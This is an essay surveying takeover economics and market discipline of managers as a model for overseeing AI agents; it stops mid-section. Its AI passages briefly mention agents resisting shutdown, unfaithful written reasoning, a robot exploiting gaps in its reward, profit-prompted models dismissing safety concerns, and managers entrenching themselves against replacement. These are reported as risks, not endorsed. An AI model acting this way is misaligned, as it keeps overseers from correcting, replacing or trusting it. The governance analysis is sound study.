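# Takeovers, shareholder activism and market discipline of managers as a model for overseeing AI agents

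## What are the market checks on managers, and what would be their counterpart for an AI agent?

A large company usually has many shareholders, who put up the money and have a claim on the profits, and a handful of managers, who decide what to make, whom to hire and how much to spend on offices and aircraft. Economists call this a principal-agent relationship, in which a principal wants a task done and an agent does it, with some freedom and with knowledge that the principal lacks. A chief executive may enjoy running a bigger company more than running a profitable one, and he knows far better than any shareholder whether last year's poor results came from bad luck or bad decisions.

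*Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) sorts this gap in knowledge by when it arises. Before hiring, a candidate knows his own weaknesses better than the employer does, so the employer may choose badly. Economists call this adverse selection. After hiring, the employer may be unable to tell good work from bad, which gives the employee room to slack or serve himself. This is called moral hazard. Closer supervision helps only up to a point, because it costs money and the principal often hired the agent for skills the principal lacks. The losses from divergent goals, together with what the principal spends on supervision, are called agency costs.

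A contract would solve the problem if it specified a reward for every action the agent might take in every situation that might arise (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018, *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*). Nobody can write such a contract, because the parties cannot foresee every situation, cannot always put what they want into unambiguous words, and cannot prove to a court everything that happened. In theory, the owners could instead sell the firm to the manager for a lump sum. The manager would then keep all the profit and have every reason to run the company well. But this works only if the manager is indifferent to risk and has enough money to buy the company, which few managers do.

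Shareholders rely on partial checks on managers. Some are internal, such as the board of directors, auditors and pay that rises with the share price. Others come from outsiders who are free to buy, sell, bid or switch for their own reasons, and this pressure is called market discipline.

### Four checks, and two ways they can work

Managers of a listed company face four market checks. A bidder can buy enough shares to take control and install new managers, and if the board objects, this is called a hostile bid. The trade in whole companies is called the market for corporate control. An activist investor can buy a minority stake and press the managers to change course. Shareholders who dislike how the company is run can sell, and heavy selling lowers the share price. Customers can buy from a rival, so a company whose managers let costs or quality slide loses revenue and may fail. Selling shares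 and switching suppliers are forms of exit, while the activist stays and uses voice.

A market check on managers can work through selection, which replaces a manager when someone uses the check, or through deterrence, which changes a manager's behaviour before anyone does. Suppose the chief executive of a chain of hardware shops keeps a company jet and a dozen shops that lose money. If a bidder buys the chain, dismisses him, closes the shops and sells the jet, that is selection, and it works whether or not he saw the bid coming. If the head of another chain reads about the deal and sells her own jet the following week, that is deterrence, since nobody has bid for her company and she keeps her job. The economists Burkart and Raff attribute both effects to an active takeover market, which moves assets to new uses and, through the threat of a bid, disciplines managers who stay in their jobs.

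Selection does not depend on an AI agent's motives, but deterrence works only if the agent foresees its replacement and acts to avoid it.

### Where a counterpart could exist for AI

An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools and some discretion to carry out tasks with many steps. The provider is the company that makes and sells the underlying model, and the deployer is the person or organisation that puts the agent to work. Kolt takes an example from Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, in which a user tells an agent to make $1 million on a retail web platform in a few months, starting with $100,000. The user cannot write down every platform and tactic the agent may use, or every case in which it should ask before spending, so the user's relationship to the agent is roughly that of a shareholder to a manager. An agent is misaligned if it pursues something other than what its principal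 wants.

*Regulating AI Agents* (2026) gives several reasons to expect trouble with the obvious remedy of watching the agent and stepping in. Agents may work at a speed and scale that no person can follow, and may pass parts of the task to other agents. An emergency switch or a rollback does little good after an irreversible action. Where close supervision is still possible, it costs money and removes much of the reason for using an agent. Shareholders rely on outsiders for rather similar reasons, which is why the question of an AI counterpart comes up. Such a counterpart could exist at three levels.

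At the lowest level, a firm can replace an agent that performs badly, such as a purchasing agent that keeps ordering the wrong parts, much as it would dismiss a human buyer. How well this works depends largely on what the firm can learn about the candidates to replace it. *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025), which models a labour market for AI agents, treats this as adverse selection, because firms have little experience with a new agent and its benchmark scores are a limited guide to real work. The model therefore gives each agent a reputation that rises and falls with the results of its earlier jobs, much like online reviews.

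Customers can also leave a provider. In that case the agent, in the economist's sense, is the company, and the pressure reaches the AI system only through the people who train it. The advantage of this indirect pressure is that, while a deployer that drops a misbehaving agent protects only itself, a provider worried about its revenue can change a model that many deployers depend on.

At the top, investors or bidders act against the AI company, as shareholders do against the managers of any company. The best-known fights over control of an AI company, however, have gone through a board and a court. In November 2023 OpenAI's board removed the chief executive, Sam Altman. According to a review on Jotwell, a site where legal scholars discuss recent work, the removal was quickly reversed to keep Altman from leaving for Microsoft with key members of his team. The board is a check from inside the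 company, and here it failed because staff were free to leave. *The Law of the Corporation as AI Law* (Gadinis, 2026) describes Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman as a fight between two founders with rival ideas of how to build AI, conducted as a dispute over charitable purpose, fiduciary duty and corporate control.

### Who has drawn the comparison, and for what purpose

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that a reward function, the rule used to train many AI systems by assigning a value to each action in each situation, is an incomplete contract. Designers leave things out of it for much the same reasons as people who draft contracts do. In the paper's example, taken from earlier work on AI safety, a robot earns a reward for moving boxes across a room. In use, it finds a vase of water in its path and knocks it over, because the reward function doesn't mention vases. A human mover whose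 contract doesn't mention vases either would walk around it. If she broke it, she might have to pay for it, lose her job or get a bad reputation in the trade, and she would probably feel ashamed. The prospect of replacement is thus only one part of the law and custom that surround a human contract. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield propose building AI systems that can consult such outside norms when their instructions don't cover a situation.

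They also identify what looks like the main obstacle to applying the theory to AI. Economists assume that a human agent already has her own interests and needs incentives to set them aside. An AI system's goal comes from its designer, so in principle the two share it. They argue that this difference shrinks once the reward the designer wrote departs from what the designer meant, because the two then pursue different goals and each may act strategically against the other.

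In *AI Governance as Corporate Governance*, Weitzel (2024) treats aligning an AI system with its user as a problem of agency costs, and aligning it with society as a problem of corporate purpose. He suggests that AI governance may be able to borrow some of corporate theory's solutions, though they will need adapting. He tested one of them, a governance structure with several tiers, on AI systems and reports better control and performance than with a single agent. But tiered governance is internal to a company, so his test leaves open whether external checks such as bidders or rival suppliers have a useful counterpart for AI agents.

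In *The Alignment Problem Is Not New*, the publisher Tim O'Reilly (2023) warns that AI systems will inherit the overriding goal of the companies that make them, which is profit. He argues that the people who should restrain companies fail to do so because share options give executives and directors the same goal. He calls for registration of powerful models, compulsory disclosure and regular audits. If he is right, pressure from investors could do harm as easily as good, because it pushes managers towards profit.

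*The Profit Alignment Problem* (2026) reports an experiment in which language models judged documents in a corporate scenario. Any profit-oriented wording in their instructions made them more likely to dismiss safety concerns, even when it also warned about the cost of missing a risk. The effect appeared only in borderline cases, and each trial used a single document in a simplified setting. Because the profit goal came from the instructions, the finding is more about what deployers ask for than about any tendencies models acquire from their developers.

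Kolt, the sceptic of the group, finds that none of the standard remedies for agency problems (incentives, monitoring and enforcement) transfers easily to AI agents. Bonuses and fines work on people because people want money, but an AI system maximises whatever its makers built it to maximise. Building in a desire for money would recreate the conflict of interest that agency law exists to control. Much of the harm also comes from incompetence rather than conflicting interests, as when a customer-service agent meets an unfamiliar question and gives a wrong answer about company policy. Monitoring requires people to check systems designed to outperform them. Enforcement includes dismissal, which may be expensive if the agent does high-stakes work, or may fail if the agent can resist a shutdown.

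Most of these objections weaken the case for deterrence. They weaken the case for selection much less, because a deployer gains by replacing an incompetent agent with a competent one, whatever either agent's motives. The exception is the cost of dismissal, which weakens the case for both.

### Six conditions for market discipline

Six conditions had to hold before the bid for the hardware chain could happen and do any good. Any of them can fail, for managers as well as for AI.

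1. *The misconduct shows in something that others can see.* The bidder could find the losses in the accounts. An AI agent can keep a fuller log of its own actions than any employee would, as Kolt points out, but the reasoning it writes down may not reflect how it reached a decision, and people outside the leading companies know little about how those companies design and test their models.

2. *Someone gains by acting on it.* The bidder bought a badly run company cheaply and expected to own a better one. With AI the party best placed to notice may have no such motive. Kolt imagines an agent that runs an online business at a profit by dubious means; its owner has little reason to complain.

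3. *A better alternative exists.* A new team can run the shops better only if it does not share the old team's faults. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, expect firms to use copies of the same agent, so that mistakes coincide where the mistakes of different people would partly cancel out. They cite the Flash Crash of 2010, which wiped out about $1 trillion in 15 minutes and which automated trading programs probably made worse. Where competing systems have the same fault, a correlated failure, a customer who switches gets nothing for the trouble. Hadfield and Koh also see a tendency towards concentration if agents become cheaper to run as they learn from their own output, and that would leave fewer rivals to switch to.

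4. *Switching is cheap enough.* Company law and company rules can make a hostile bid slow and expensive. The customer of an AI provider faces switching costs of another sort: money, time, data and habit. These could grow if, as Hadfield and Koh suggest may happen, agents of one type work best with others of the same type.

5. *The agent or its maker responds.* The executive who sold her jet had a job to lose that paid more than she could earn elsewhere. Economists call the extra, which the owners must leave her so that she has a reason to do the work properly, an agency rent. An AI agent may have nothing of the kind. Its maker does, and Kolt notes an argument by the legal scholars Assaf Jacob and Roy Shapira that producers of AI systems may be highly sensitive to their reputations and could train agents to take reputation into account. *Tempting the Agent* (2026) points to a way round this: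 whoever controls an agent can build up a good name, spend it on one large fraud and come back under a new identity. If new identities cost little, reputation alone may restrain nobody. One remedy that Hadfield and Koh discuss is to register every agent that makes contracts to a person or firm who answers for it in law, though they add that few legal regimes hold people liable for conduct they could not have foreseen.

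6. *The harm falls on those who can switch.* Shareholders bore the losses of the hardware chain, and shareholders could sell. The people whom Purdue Pharma harmed when it marketed the opioid OxyContin as non-addictive were in no such position, and by the time the company paid a price, O'Reilly writes, most of the damage was beyond repair. Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, draw the matching line for AI. Direct alignment concerns whether a system accomplishes the goals of whoever operates it; social alignment concerns its effects on everyone else. A deployer has every reason to drop an agent that fails on the direct kind. If the agent serves its deployer well and does its damage to strangers, the deployer has no cause to leave, and the strangers have no contract to cancel.

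## How is the threat of a takeover supposed to discipline managers?

Until the 1960s economists judged mergers mainly by their effect on competition. In *Mergers and the Market for Corporate Control* (1965), the law professor Henry Manne argued that control of a company is a valuable asset in itself, and that many mergers probably happen because a buyer thinks he can use that control better than the people who have it.

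*Cash Tender Offers for Shares* (1967) sets out the steps. Shareholders who dislike the way managers run a company sell their shares, and the price falls until it reflects the quality of the management. An outsider who thinks he can do better buys enough shares for control, often through a tender offer, made directly to shareholders at a price above the market. He runs the company better and can sell at a profit as soon as the share price rises. Managers of other companies know that someone could do the same to them, so they try to keep their share price as high as that of others in the industry.

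Manne's example is the Capital Transit Company, which ran public transport in Washington, D.C. The investor Louis Wolfson took it over in 1949. The company had far more cash than it needed and paid low dividends, and its earnings had been falling since 1941. Manne reasons that the shares were cheap because investors expected the managers to use up the cash in an inefficient business. Wolfson could make a large profit simply by paying the cash out to shareholders, himself included.

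The argument assumes that the share price closely tracks how well managers run the company. McChesney (1999), in *Manne, Mergers, and the Market for Corporate Control*, points out that this was a bold assumption in 1965, before economists had developed the theory that share prices reflect available information. Manne defines poor management by the share price: a company is poorly managed if some other feasible policy would make its shares worth more. By that definition, a company can be very well managed while making its money by harming outsiders.

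Manne adds that managers don't need to understand any of this, because those who let the share price fall lose their jobs, which is a selection effect rather than deterrence.

### What a bid has to earn

Bids are expensive, and the expense shelters a good deal of bad management. Take the chain of hardware shops again, and suppose that all its shares together are worth $70 million under the present managers. Shareholders will not sell control at the market price, so the bidder offers a premium of 30%, which brings the price to $91 million. Bankers, lawyers and the search for a target cost him another $5 million. He makes a profit only if the company is worth more than $96 million under better managers. In general, a bid pays only if

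value under new managers > (1 + premium) × present value + cost of bidding.

The present managers can therefore waste up to $26 million, more than a quarter of what the company could be worth, before anyone gains by removing them. A manager who understands this can keep his jet and his loss-making shops as long as he stays under that limit. The limit depends heavily on the premium. At 15%, the bidder needs $85.5 million to break even, and the limit falls to $15.5 million. Both premiums are plausible, since *Takeovers*, a research survey by Burkart and Panunzi (2006), reports that shareholders of American target companies typically gain 15 to 30% around the announcement of a bid.

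The $5 million includes the cost of choosing a target. A bidder must find a badly run company, be fairly sure that he can get control and run it better, and expect the stock market to recognise the improvement. He also pays for research on companies that turn out to be well run.

In a proxy fight, an outsider asks the other shareholders to vote for his candidates for the board. This looks cheaper than buying the company, but Manne points out that the outsider gains little from the rise in the share price if he wins, because most of the shares belong to other people. Manne counts only eighteen companies that had a proxy fight over the election of directors in fiscal year 1964.

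### Why small shareholders may refuse to sell

Manne wrote his 1967 article to oppose a bill that would have made bidders disclose their plans. Manuel Cohen, chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, had defended disclosure with an example. A bidder offers $6 each for shares that trade at $5, but he could close the company and sell its assets for $15 a share. Cohen thought shareholders should know about the $15. Manne replied that the bidder was acting only for the undisclosed $9 a share, and that without him the shareholders would be left with their $5 shares.

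Thirteen years later, Grossman and Hart (1980), in *Takeover Bids, the Free-Rider Problem, and the Theory of the Corporation*, argued that the bidder might get nothing even if he kept his plans secret. Suppose the hardware chain has a million shares, each worth $70 now and $110 under the bidder, and he offers $91 a share on condition that he gets at least half of them. A shareholder with a hundred shares knows that her decision will not determine whether the bid succeeds. If it fails, the offer lapses and her shares are worth $70 each whatever she did. If it succeeds, she gets $91 for each share she sold, while each share she kept is worth $110. So she keeps her shares, other small shareholders do the same for the same reason, and the bid fails.

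The shareholders don't need to know the $110 figure. They can infer that the shares will be worth more than the offer, since otherwise the bidder would lose money by making it. The bidder therefore has to offer the full $110 to win, so he gains nothing on the shares and loses the $5 million he spent on the bid. Economists call this the free-rider problem, because each shareholder hopes to enjoy the improvement while others sell at a price low enough to make the bid worthwhile. Free-riding is a much more serious objection than the cost of the premium, because it could protect managers however much they waste, while the premium protects only those who waste up to $26 million.

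Grossman and Hart assume so many shareholders that no single one affects whether a bid succeeds. In a company with fewer, larger shareholders, each may suspect that the bid depends on him, and he will then accept a little less than the full value.

Burkart and Panunzi discuss other ways bidders can get around the problem, all of which leave the bidder with a gain that the other shareholders don't share.

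- *Private gains.* Grossman and Hart suggested that shareholders could write into the company's charter a right for the bidder to keep part of the improved value. He might, for instance, sell the chain's goods cheaply to another company that he owns. If he can keep 10% of $110 million, he has $11 million for himself and the shares are worth only $99 each to anyone who holds on. Shareholders will then sell at $99, and after his costs he makes $6 million. They do well out of it too, since a rule that forbade him any private gain would leave them at $70.
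- *Debt.* The bidder can borrow against the chain's own assets. Lenders have to get their money before shareholders do, so the shares are worth less to those who hold on, while some of the borrowed money goes to the bidder.
- *Squeeze-out.* The law may let a bidder who has bought nearly all the shares force the remaining owners to sell at the same price. Holding out then brings no reward. The European Union's takeover directive sets the threshold at 90% and lets member states raise it to 95%.
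- *An early stake.* A bidder can quietly buy some shares at $70 before he makes his offer. He gains $40 on each of them even if he pays $110 for the rest. To cover his $5 million he would need an eighth of the company. American law, however, makes investors report a stake of 5%, and with only that much he would gain $2 million and lose $3 million on the whole venture.

Burkart and Panunzi infer from the large gains of target shareholders that bidders in advanced economies cannot keep much for themselves, and that too few worthwhile takeovers happen.

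Shareholders who act separately can also let a bad bid through. Suppose the shares are worth $70, and a bidder who would run the chain down until they were worth $50 offers $60. A shareholder who expects the bid to succeed will take the $60 rather than be left with $50, although all the shareholders would do better if they all refused. Selection would then put a worse manager in place. Burkart and Panunzi doubt that this happens often, since target shareholders usually gain a lot from takeovers. *Takeover Bids vs. Proxy Fights in Contests for Corporate Control* (Bebchuk and Hart, 2001) offers one remedy for both problems, which is to let shareholders vote on the offer and make the majority's decision binding on everyone.

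### What a well-informed bidder adds

Shareholders who dismiss the head of the hardware chain after every bad year punish him for slumps in house-building, but if they never dismiss him, he has little to fear. David Scharfstein's *The Disciplinary Role of Takeovers* (1988) considers a bidder who knows more than the shareholders about the company's circumstances. This bidder gains from a takeover when the shares are cheap because the managers have neglected the business, but not when they are cheap because people are building fewer houses, since new managers would face the same slump. The threat therefore falls mainly on neglectful managers, which makes it more accurate than a rule that ties pay or dismissal to results alone.

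But this works only if someone investigates the company. Investigating is expensive, and the more of the takeover gain shareholders keep by holding out, the less reason a bidder has to do it.

### How a manager can protect himself without improving

A manager who fears a takeover bid can respond by running the company better, as Manne expected, or by protecting his own job in ways that harm the company.

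The threat of a takeover can also lead managers to sacrifice the future for today's share price, as Jeremy Stein argued in *Takeover Threats and Managerial Myopia* (1988). Suppose a retail chain's shops are worth $70 million, and it also owns land that will be worth $30 million once a new road opens. Outsiders value the land at $5 million, so the shares trade at a total of $75 million. A bidder who knows about the road offers $90 million, and the shareholders, who don't know about it, accept and lose $10 million. The manager could prevent this by selling the land now for $26 million, which would show outsiders that the company is worth $96 million. Selling early would lose $4 million of the land's value but avoid the $10 million loss.

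So even a loyal manager may act short-sightedly. According to Burkart and Panunzi, he may sell an asset that is worth more inside the company than outside it when no other signal will convince shareholders. He may also cut research and maintenance, because their costs reduce this year's profit and their benefits come later. A less scrupulous manager may hide his losses.

In Stein's argument shareholders sell for too little, while in Grossman and Hart's they hold out for the full value, so the two problems are unlikely to both be severe in the same bid. But fixing one can make the other worse. For example, a squeeze-out rule makes bids profitable by letting the bidder pay less than the shares will be worth, which gives the manager of an undervalued company more reason to worry about a low bid.

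Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny described another kind of self-protection in *Management Entrenchment* (1989). A manager can invest in things that are worth more under him than under anyone who might replace him. Suppose a rival team could make the hardware chain worth $100 million, enough to justify a bid. The chief executive then spends heavily on a business supplying builders he has known for years. The company's value under him falls from $70 million to $68 million, but its value under the rival team, who don't know the builders, falls to $92 million. A bidder would have to pay $88.4 million for the company plus $5 million of costs, a total of $93.4 million, so he stays away.

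The purchase has made the company poorer but the chief executive's job safer. He can also ask for more pay, since the shareholders would now lose more by letting him go. It's hard to prove that he did anything wrong, because the purchase looks like an ordinary business decision. An agent can entrench itself in this way without special legal protection, as long as it has some say in how its principal organises the work.

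### Takeover defences

Managers can also protect themselves openly, with takeover defences. Karpoff and Wittry (2022), in *Corporate Takeover Defenses*, define a defence as a provision in a company's charter or bylaws, an action by its board, or a state law that overtly raises the cost of an unsolicited bid. A defence that added $10 million to the bidder's costs would raise his break-even point for the hardware chain from $96 million to $106 million, so the managers could safely waste $36 million instead of $26 million. Over 99% of the mature American companies in Karpoff and Wittry's data have at least one of six common defences.

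The best-known defence is the poison pill, which American companies first adopted in 1982. As Armour and Skeel explain in *The Divergence of U.S. and UK Takeover Regulation* (2007), a pill takes effect when a bidder passes a set stake, usually 10 to 15%. The other shareholders may then buy two new shares for the price of one. Suppose a company has 100 shares worth $70 each and the bidder owns 15. If the other shareholders buy two new shares for $70 for every share they own, the company takes in $5,950 and ends up with 270 shares worth about $48 each. The bidder's stake falls from 15% to under 6% of the company and loses nearly a third of its value.

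The threat of a poison pill is normally enough to stop a bidder. The board can withdraw the pill, so he has to persuade the directors, who may well owe their seats to the managers he wants to replace, or win a vote to install directors of his own. A staggered board makes the second route slower, because only a minority of directors, typically a third, stand for election each year. He would have to win two annual elections to get a majority, and keep his financing in place in the meantime. Armour and Skeel write that managers with both a pill and a staggered board have almost complete discretion to resist.

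Other defences raise the cost in different ways:

- A supermajority rule requires perhaps two-thirds or more of the votes to approve a merger, so the bidder must buy more shares or win over more shareholders.
- A fair-price rule limits offers in two stages, in which shareholders who sell late get less. Such offers put pressure on shareholders to sell early, and the rule takes away that pressure.
- Limits on special meetings force a bidder to wait for the annual meeting before he can put anything to a vote.
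- Dual-class shares give some owners, often the founders, more votes per share. A bidder can then buy most of the company and still lose every vote.
- In the Pac-Man defence, named after the video game, the target company starts buying shares in the bidder.

Many researchers also count as takeover defenses golden parachutes, which are large payments to managers who lose their jobs in a takeover. But Karpoff and Wittry note that most evidence suggests these payments make takeovers easier. A manager who would receive a large payment has less reason to fight a takeover.

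American states add defences by law. Under a Delaware law of 1988, anyone who acquires a Delaware company without its directors' prior approval must wait three years before merging it with another company or selling its assets. Karpoff and Wittry count 33 states with some version of this rule. Suppose the bidder's $40 million improvement to the hardware chain depends entirely on combining it with his own shops. At an interest rate of 10%, the same gain delayed by three years is worth about $30 million today, which cuts his profit after the premium and costs from $14 million to $4 million. The target's board can usually lift the restriction, so the bidder again has to negotiate with the people he wants to remove.

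Britain leaves the decision to shareholders. Once a bid is expected, managers may not act to frustrate it without the shareholders' consent, and the rules forbid poison pills outright.

Lawyers disagree about which approach is better. Gilson, in *A Structural Approach to Corporations*, sees an inherent conflict of interest in American practice, because a tender offer lets shareholders sell at a good price but is also the main way to force managers out. Supporters of defences answer that a board able to refuse a first offer can hold out for a better one, and that managers with some protection can invest for the long run, which would reduce the problem Stein described. Armour and Skeel reply that a veto helps shareholders only if the directors use it on their behalf. They add that it does most of its harm when no bid is expected, because managers who can block a takeover have little reason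 to fear that poor results will lead to one.

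## Do takeovers in fact remove bad managers and keep the others in line?

If takeovers remove bad managers, the acquired companies should have been doing worse than similar companies before the sale, and their managers should leave soon after it. Researchers have easily found the departures but have had much more trouble finding the poor performance.

### Which companies attract hostile bids

*Characteristics of Hostile and Friendly Takeover Targets* (Morck, Shleifer and Vishny, 1987) follows 454 large American companies from the 1980 Fortune 500. Between 1981 and 1985, 82 of them were acquired, some by other companies and some by their own managers. The paper classifies 40 of these takeovers as hostile, meaning that the board had not negotiated the first bid and did not accept it as made, and the other 42 as friendly.

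They compared the groups by Tobin's Q, the market value of a company divided by the cost of replacing its tangible assets. If investors value the hardware chain at $70 million, and building and stocking the same shops from scratch would cost $100 million, its Q is 0.7. A low Q may mean that the managers are getting too little out of the assets, or that nobody could get much out of them.

| Average in 1980 | All 454 companies | Friendly targets | Hostile targets |
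|---|---|---|---|
| Tobin's Q | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.52 |
| Growth rate of the workforce | 2.7% | 2.6% | 1.4% |
| Founding family among the top managers | 24% | 40% | 10% |
| Stake owned by the top two officers | 6.4% | 14.5% | 3.2% |

Hostile targets differ from the average company on every measure, but only the differences in Q and in founding families are unlikely to be due to chance. Friendly targets resemble the average company except in their ownership. Of fourteen founder-run companies that other firms bought in friendly deals, eleven were sold because the founder or his family wanted to get out.

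So far this fits Manne's account. But Morck and colleagues split each company's Q into its industry's average and the company's difference from that average, and only the industry average clearly predicted hostile bids. A badly run steelmaker was hardly more likely to receive a hostile bid than a well-run one, and both were more likely to receive one than a company in a thriving industry.

One explanation is that a whole industry can be mismanaged at once. The oil companies kept spending on exploration as the oil price fell, so Gulf Oil could have been worth buying even if it was no worse than its rivals. Other explanations fit the same figures. Foreign competition or new technology may have ruined an industry whose managers did nothing wrong. American tax law at the time also let some buyers write off old factories a second time, which made companies with old factories worth more to those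 buyers than to existing shareholders.

*Alternative Mechanisms for Corporate Control* (Morck, Shleifer and Vishny, 1988), a second paper on the same companies, looks at what boards did over the same period. It identifies 93 companies that were not taken over but where none of the executives who signed the 1980 letter to shareholders signed the 1985 one. These companies had done badly compared with others in their industries, but the industries themselves were not in particular trouble. Hostile bidders mainly targeted companies in troubled industries, and the evidence that those companies lagged their peers was weaker.

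A board can see when its chief executive is doing worse than his rivals, and can dismiss him. When the rivals are losing money too, the directors may not know whether he is to blame, or they may know that factories must close and refuse to force the closures. Hostile bidders then make the changes that the board won't. They also seem to remove some executives whom boards cannot control. Companies run by one fairly young boss were less likely than average to replace their top managers without a takeover, and more likely to receive a hostile bid. On this evidence, hostile takeovers mostly shrink declining industries rather than remove bad managers in general.

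### Whether the managers leave, and which ones

Martin and McConnell (1991), in *Corporate Performance, Corporate Takeovers, and Management Turnover*, tracked the top managers of 253 American companies taken over through tender offers between 1958 and 1984. In the five years before the bid, an average of 9.9% of the companies changed their top manager each year. Between the announcement of the bid and the first anniversary of the takeover, about fourteen months, 41.9% did. Another 19% did in the following year.

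In more than half of the cases in those fourteen months, the replacement came from outside the company, compared with 13 to 25% in studies of companies that were not takeover targets. Few of the departures were announced as dismissals. The *Wall Street Journal* reported on 111 of them and gave poor performance as the reason for five. The most common explanation was the change in control.

Martin and McConnell tested whether takeovers remove bad managers by comparing 141 companies whose top manager left within two years of the takeover with 112 whose manager stayed. They measured share returns from four years before the bid to three months before it. Shares had trailed others in the industry by about 15% at companies whose manager later left, and had done about as well as the industry at the rest. New owners thus seem to judge managers by their results.

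But the companies that lost their managers had done about as well as the stock market, because the industries where bidders were buying had beaten the market. The 253 targets as a group had not lagged their industries by more than chance could explain. So the evidence that new owners sort good managers from bad once in control is much stronger than the evidence that they choose companies because the managers are bad.

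Whether the bid was hostile also made little difference. The top manager left within the fourteen months in 42.5% of hostile takeovers and 41.3% of friendly ones, and the two groups of companies had performed about equally well beforehand. Morck and his co-authors had supposed that hostile bids are usually the ones that discipline managers. Both results could be right because the samples differ. Many of Martin and McConnell's deals took place long before the 1980s, and not all the targets were Fortune 500 companies. Still, the number of hostile bids may not be a good measure of how often bidders try to discipline managers.

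### Where the gains came from

Shareholders of target companies gain a lot, and defenders of takeovers often treat the gain as a measure of how much the old managers were wasting. In *Hostile Takeovers in the 1980s*, Bhagat, Shleifer and Vishny (1990) tried to find the source of these gains in all 62 hostile contests of 1984 to 1986 with a price of at least $50 million. Fifty of the targets were sold and twelve stayed independent. A merged company publishes joint accounts, which hide what happened to the part it bought, so the researchers pieced together changes at the targets from annual reports, newspapers and other published sources. Some changes went unreported, so most of their estimates are probably too low.

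Layoffs accounted for perhaps 10 to 20% of the average premium, and they fell disproportionately on senior white-collar staff. For the hardware chain's $21 million premium, that would be $2 to $4 million. Tax savings usually accounted for somewhat less, though they mattered in more cases. Large cuts in investment were rare. Bidders sometimes overpaid, and their own shareholders' losses financed the premium, but those losses were usually small.

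Bhagat and colleagues' main finding was that 72% of the assets that changed hands went to companies that already owned similar ones. Most bidders were in the same business as the target or a closely related one, and they sold off about 30% of what they had bought, mostly to other companies in the same line. Two or three years later, investment companies, corporate raiders and management buyout teams still held only 20% of the assets. Bhagat and colleagues conclude that the hostile takeovers of the 1980s mostly served to break up conglomerates, which are companies that own unrelated businesses.

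This is partly discipline, because managers had put those unrelated businesses together and the bidders split them up. But a company that buys a rival in its own trade may gain by sharing warehouses or by raising prices, and the study could not separate the two. It also reports that economists disagree about layoffs. Some count the wages saved as a pure gain in efficiency, but Andrei Shleifer and Lawrence Summers argued that long-serving staff may have worked on an unwritten understanding that their jobs were safe, in which case part of the saving is money taken from employees. A premium can therefore include transfers from customers, workers and taxpayers as well as the recovery of waste.

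### Whether the targets had done badly at all

A larger study, *Do Takeover Targets Underperform?* (Agrawal and Jaffe, 2003), found little evidence that target companies had performed poorly before the takeover, in either operating results or share returns. This was true even of the takeovers most likely to be disciplinary.

Earlier research had produced conflicting results, as Agrawal and Jaffe (2002) show in *The Disciplinary Motive for Takeovers*, a review written to accompany the study. Robert Smiley found that the targets of 95 tender offers from 1956 to 1970 had underperformed expectations by more than 55% over the previous ten years. Paul Malatesta found that the targets of 85 mergers from 1969 to 1974 had outperformed expectations by nearly 13% over the three years ending two years before the bid. Julian Franks and Colin Mayer compared 33 British companies taken over in hostile bids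 with similar companies that had not merged. They found no difference in earlier share returns and rejected the view that hostile takeovers are disciplinary.

Mark Mitchell and Kenneth Lehn provide the best evidence in the review that takeovers discipline managers. They found that, among 1,158 public companies, those that had made acquisitions investors disliked were more likely to become takeover targets themselves. Agrawal and Jaffe call this indirect evidence, because it concerns one type of decision rather than the company's overall results.

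Share returns are a bad way to detect steady mismanagement. Suppose the head of the hardware chain has kept it a quarter below its potential value for twenty years. The share price has been low throughout, so someone who buys at that price earns an ordinary return. Returns would reveal the mismanagement only if it got worse. Profits can reveal steady mismanagement, since a chain that has always been wasteful earns less than its rivals every year, but Agrawal and Jaffe found little sign of trouble in profits either.

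### Low prices and the bids they attract

Edmans, Goldstein and Jiang (2011), in *The Real Effects of Financial Markets*, offer another reason why researchers might miss a real link between low share prices and takeovers. Suppose the hardware chain could be worth $100 million and its shares trade at a total of $70 million. The low price attracts a bidder, word spreads, and the shares rise to $85 million before he announces a bid. A researcher who uses the price just before the announcement finds a discount of 15%, although the discount that attracted the bidder was 30%. The low price prompted the bid (the trigger effect) and the expected bid raised the price (the anticipation effect), so each effect obscures the other in the data.

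To isolate the trigger effect, the study needed something that lowers a company's share price without otherwise affecting its business or its chances of a merger, and it used withdrawals from mutual funds. When savers take their money out, a fund has to sell shares, and heavy selling pushes down the prices of those shares whatever the merits of each company. The study calculated the sales that withdrawals would be expected to cause, leaving out what fund managers actually chose to sell, because those choices might reflect inside knowledge. Prices fell and took about two years to recover fully.

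Their data cover 6,555 bids between 1980 and 2007. They measured each company's discount against a successful company in the same industry or with similar characteristics, then compared companies at the 25th and 75th percentiles of discount. In the raw data, the larger discount went with a rise of one percentage point in the chance of a bid the following year. When they used only the price changes caused by withdrawals, the rise was seven points, slightly more than the average company's chance of a bid in a given year, which was about 6%.

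The size of this effect is now in doubt. Wardlaw (2020), in *Measuring Mutual Fund Flow Pressure as Shock to Stock Returns*, showed that the usual measure of pressure from withdrawals, traced there to Edmans, Goldstein and Jiang, accidentally includes the share's own return in the same quarter. A company whose shares fell because its business was getting worse can therefore appear to have been hit by withdrawals. With the error removed, withdrawals hardly moved prices, and many published results that relied on the method disappeared. Berger (2019) had already concluded that selection bias explained the method's results for investment, share issues and payouts to shareholders. The seven-point figure needs retesting with a corrected measure before anyone relies on it.

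Even if the finding held up, it would show that bidders are drawn to cheap shares rather than to bad managers, because the method relies on price falls that are not the managers' fault. A chief executive in that position has a strong reason to keep his share price up, but he could also lose his job because savers elsewhere panicked. Scharfstein's bidder, who can tell a neglected business from an unlucky one, would not have tried to take over his company.

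The anticipation effect could also protect bad managers. If investors expect someone to buy a badly run company, its share price rises, the purchase becomes too expensive, and the managers keep their jobs. Edmans and colleagues cite a 2005 newspaper report that small American banks had become hard to acquire because their share prices already included the takeover premium investors hoped for.

### Did anti-takeover laws make managers lazier?

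Deterrence is harder to study than selection, because it acts on companies that nobody bids for. Researchers need to compare companies that are alike except in how much their managers fear a bid. American states seemed to make this comparison possible in the 1980s and early 1990s, when one after another passed laws against hostile takeovers. Economists call such an accidental comparison a natural experiment.

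The best-known study of this kind is *Enjoying the Quiet Life?* (2003), by Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan. A company is subject to the corporate law of the state where it is incorporated, which is often not where its factories are. Two factories in Ohio may therefore face the same local wages and the same slump, while only one belongs to a company incorporated in a state that has just protected managers from takeovers. The study compares such factories to remove the effect of local conditions.

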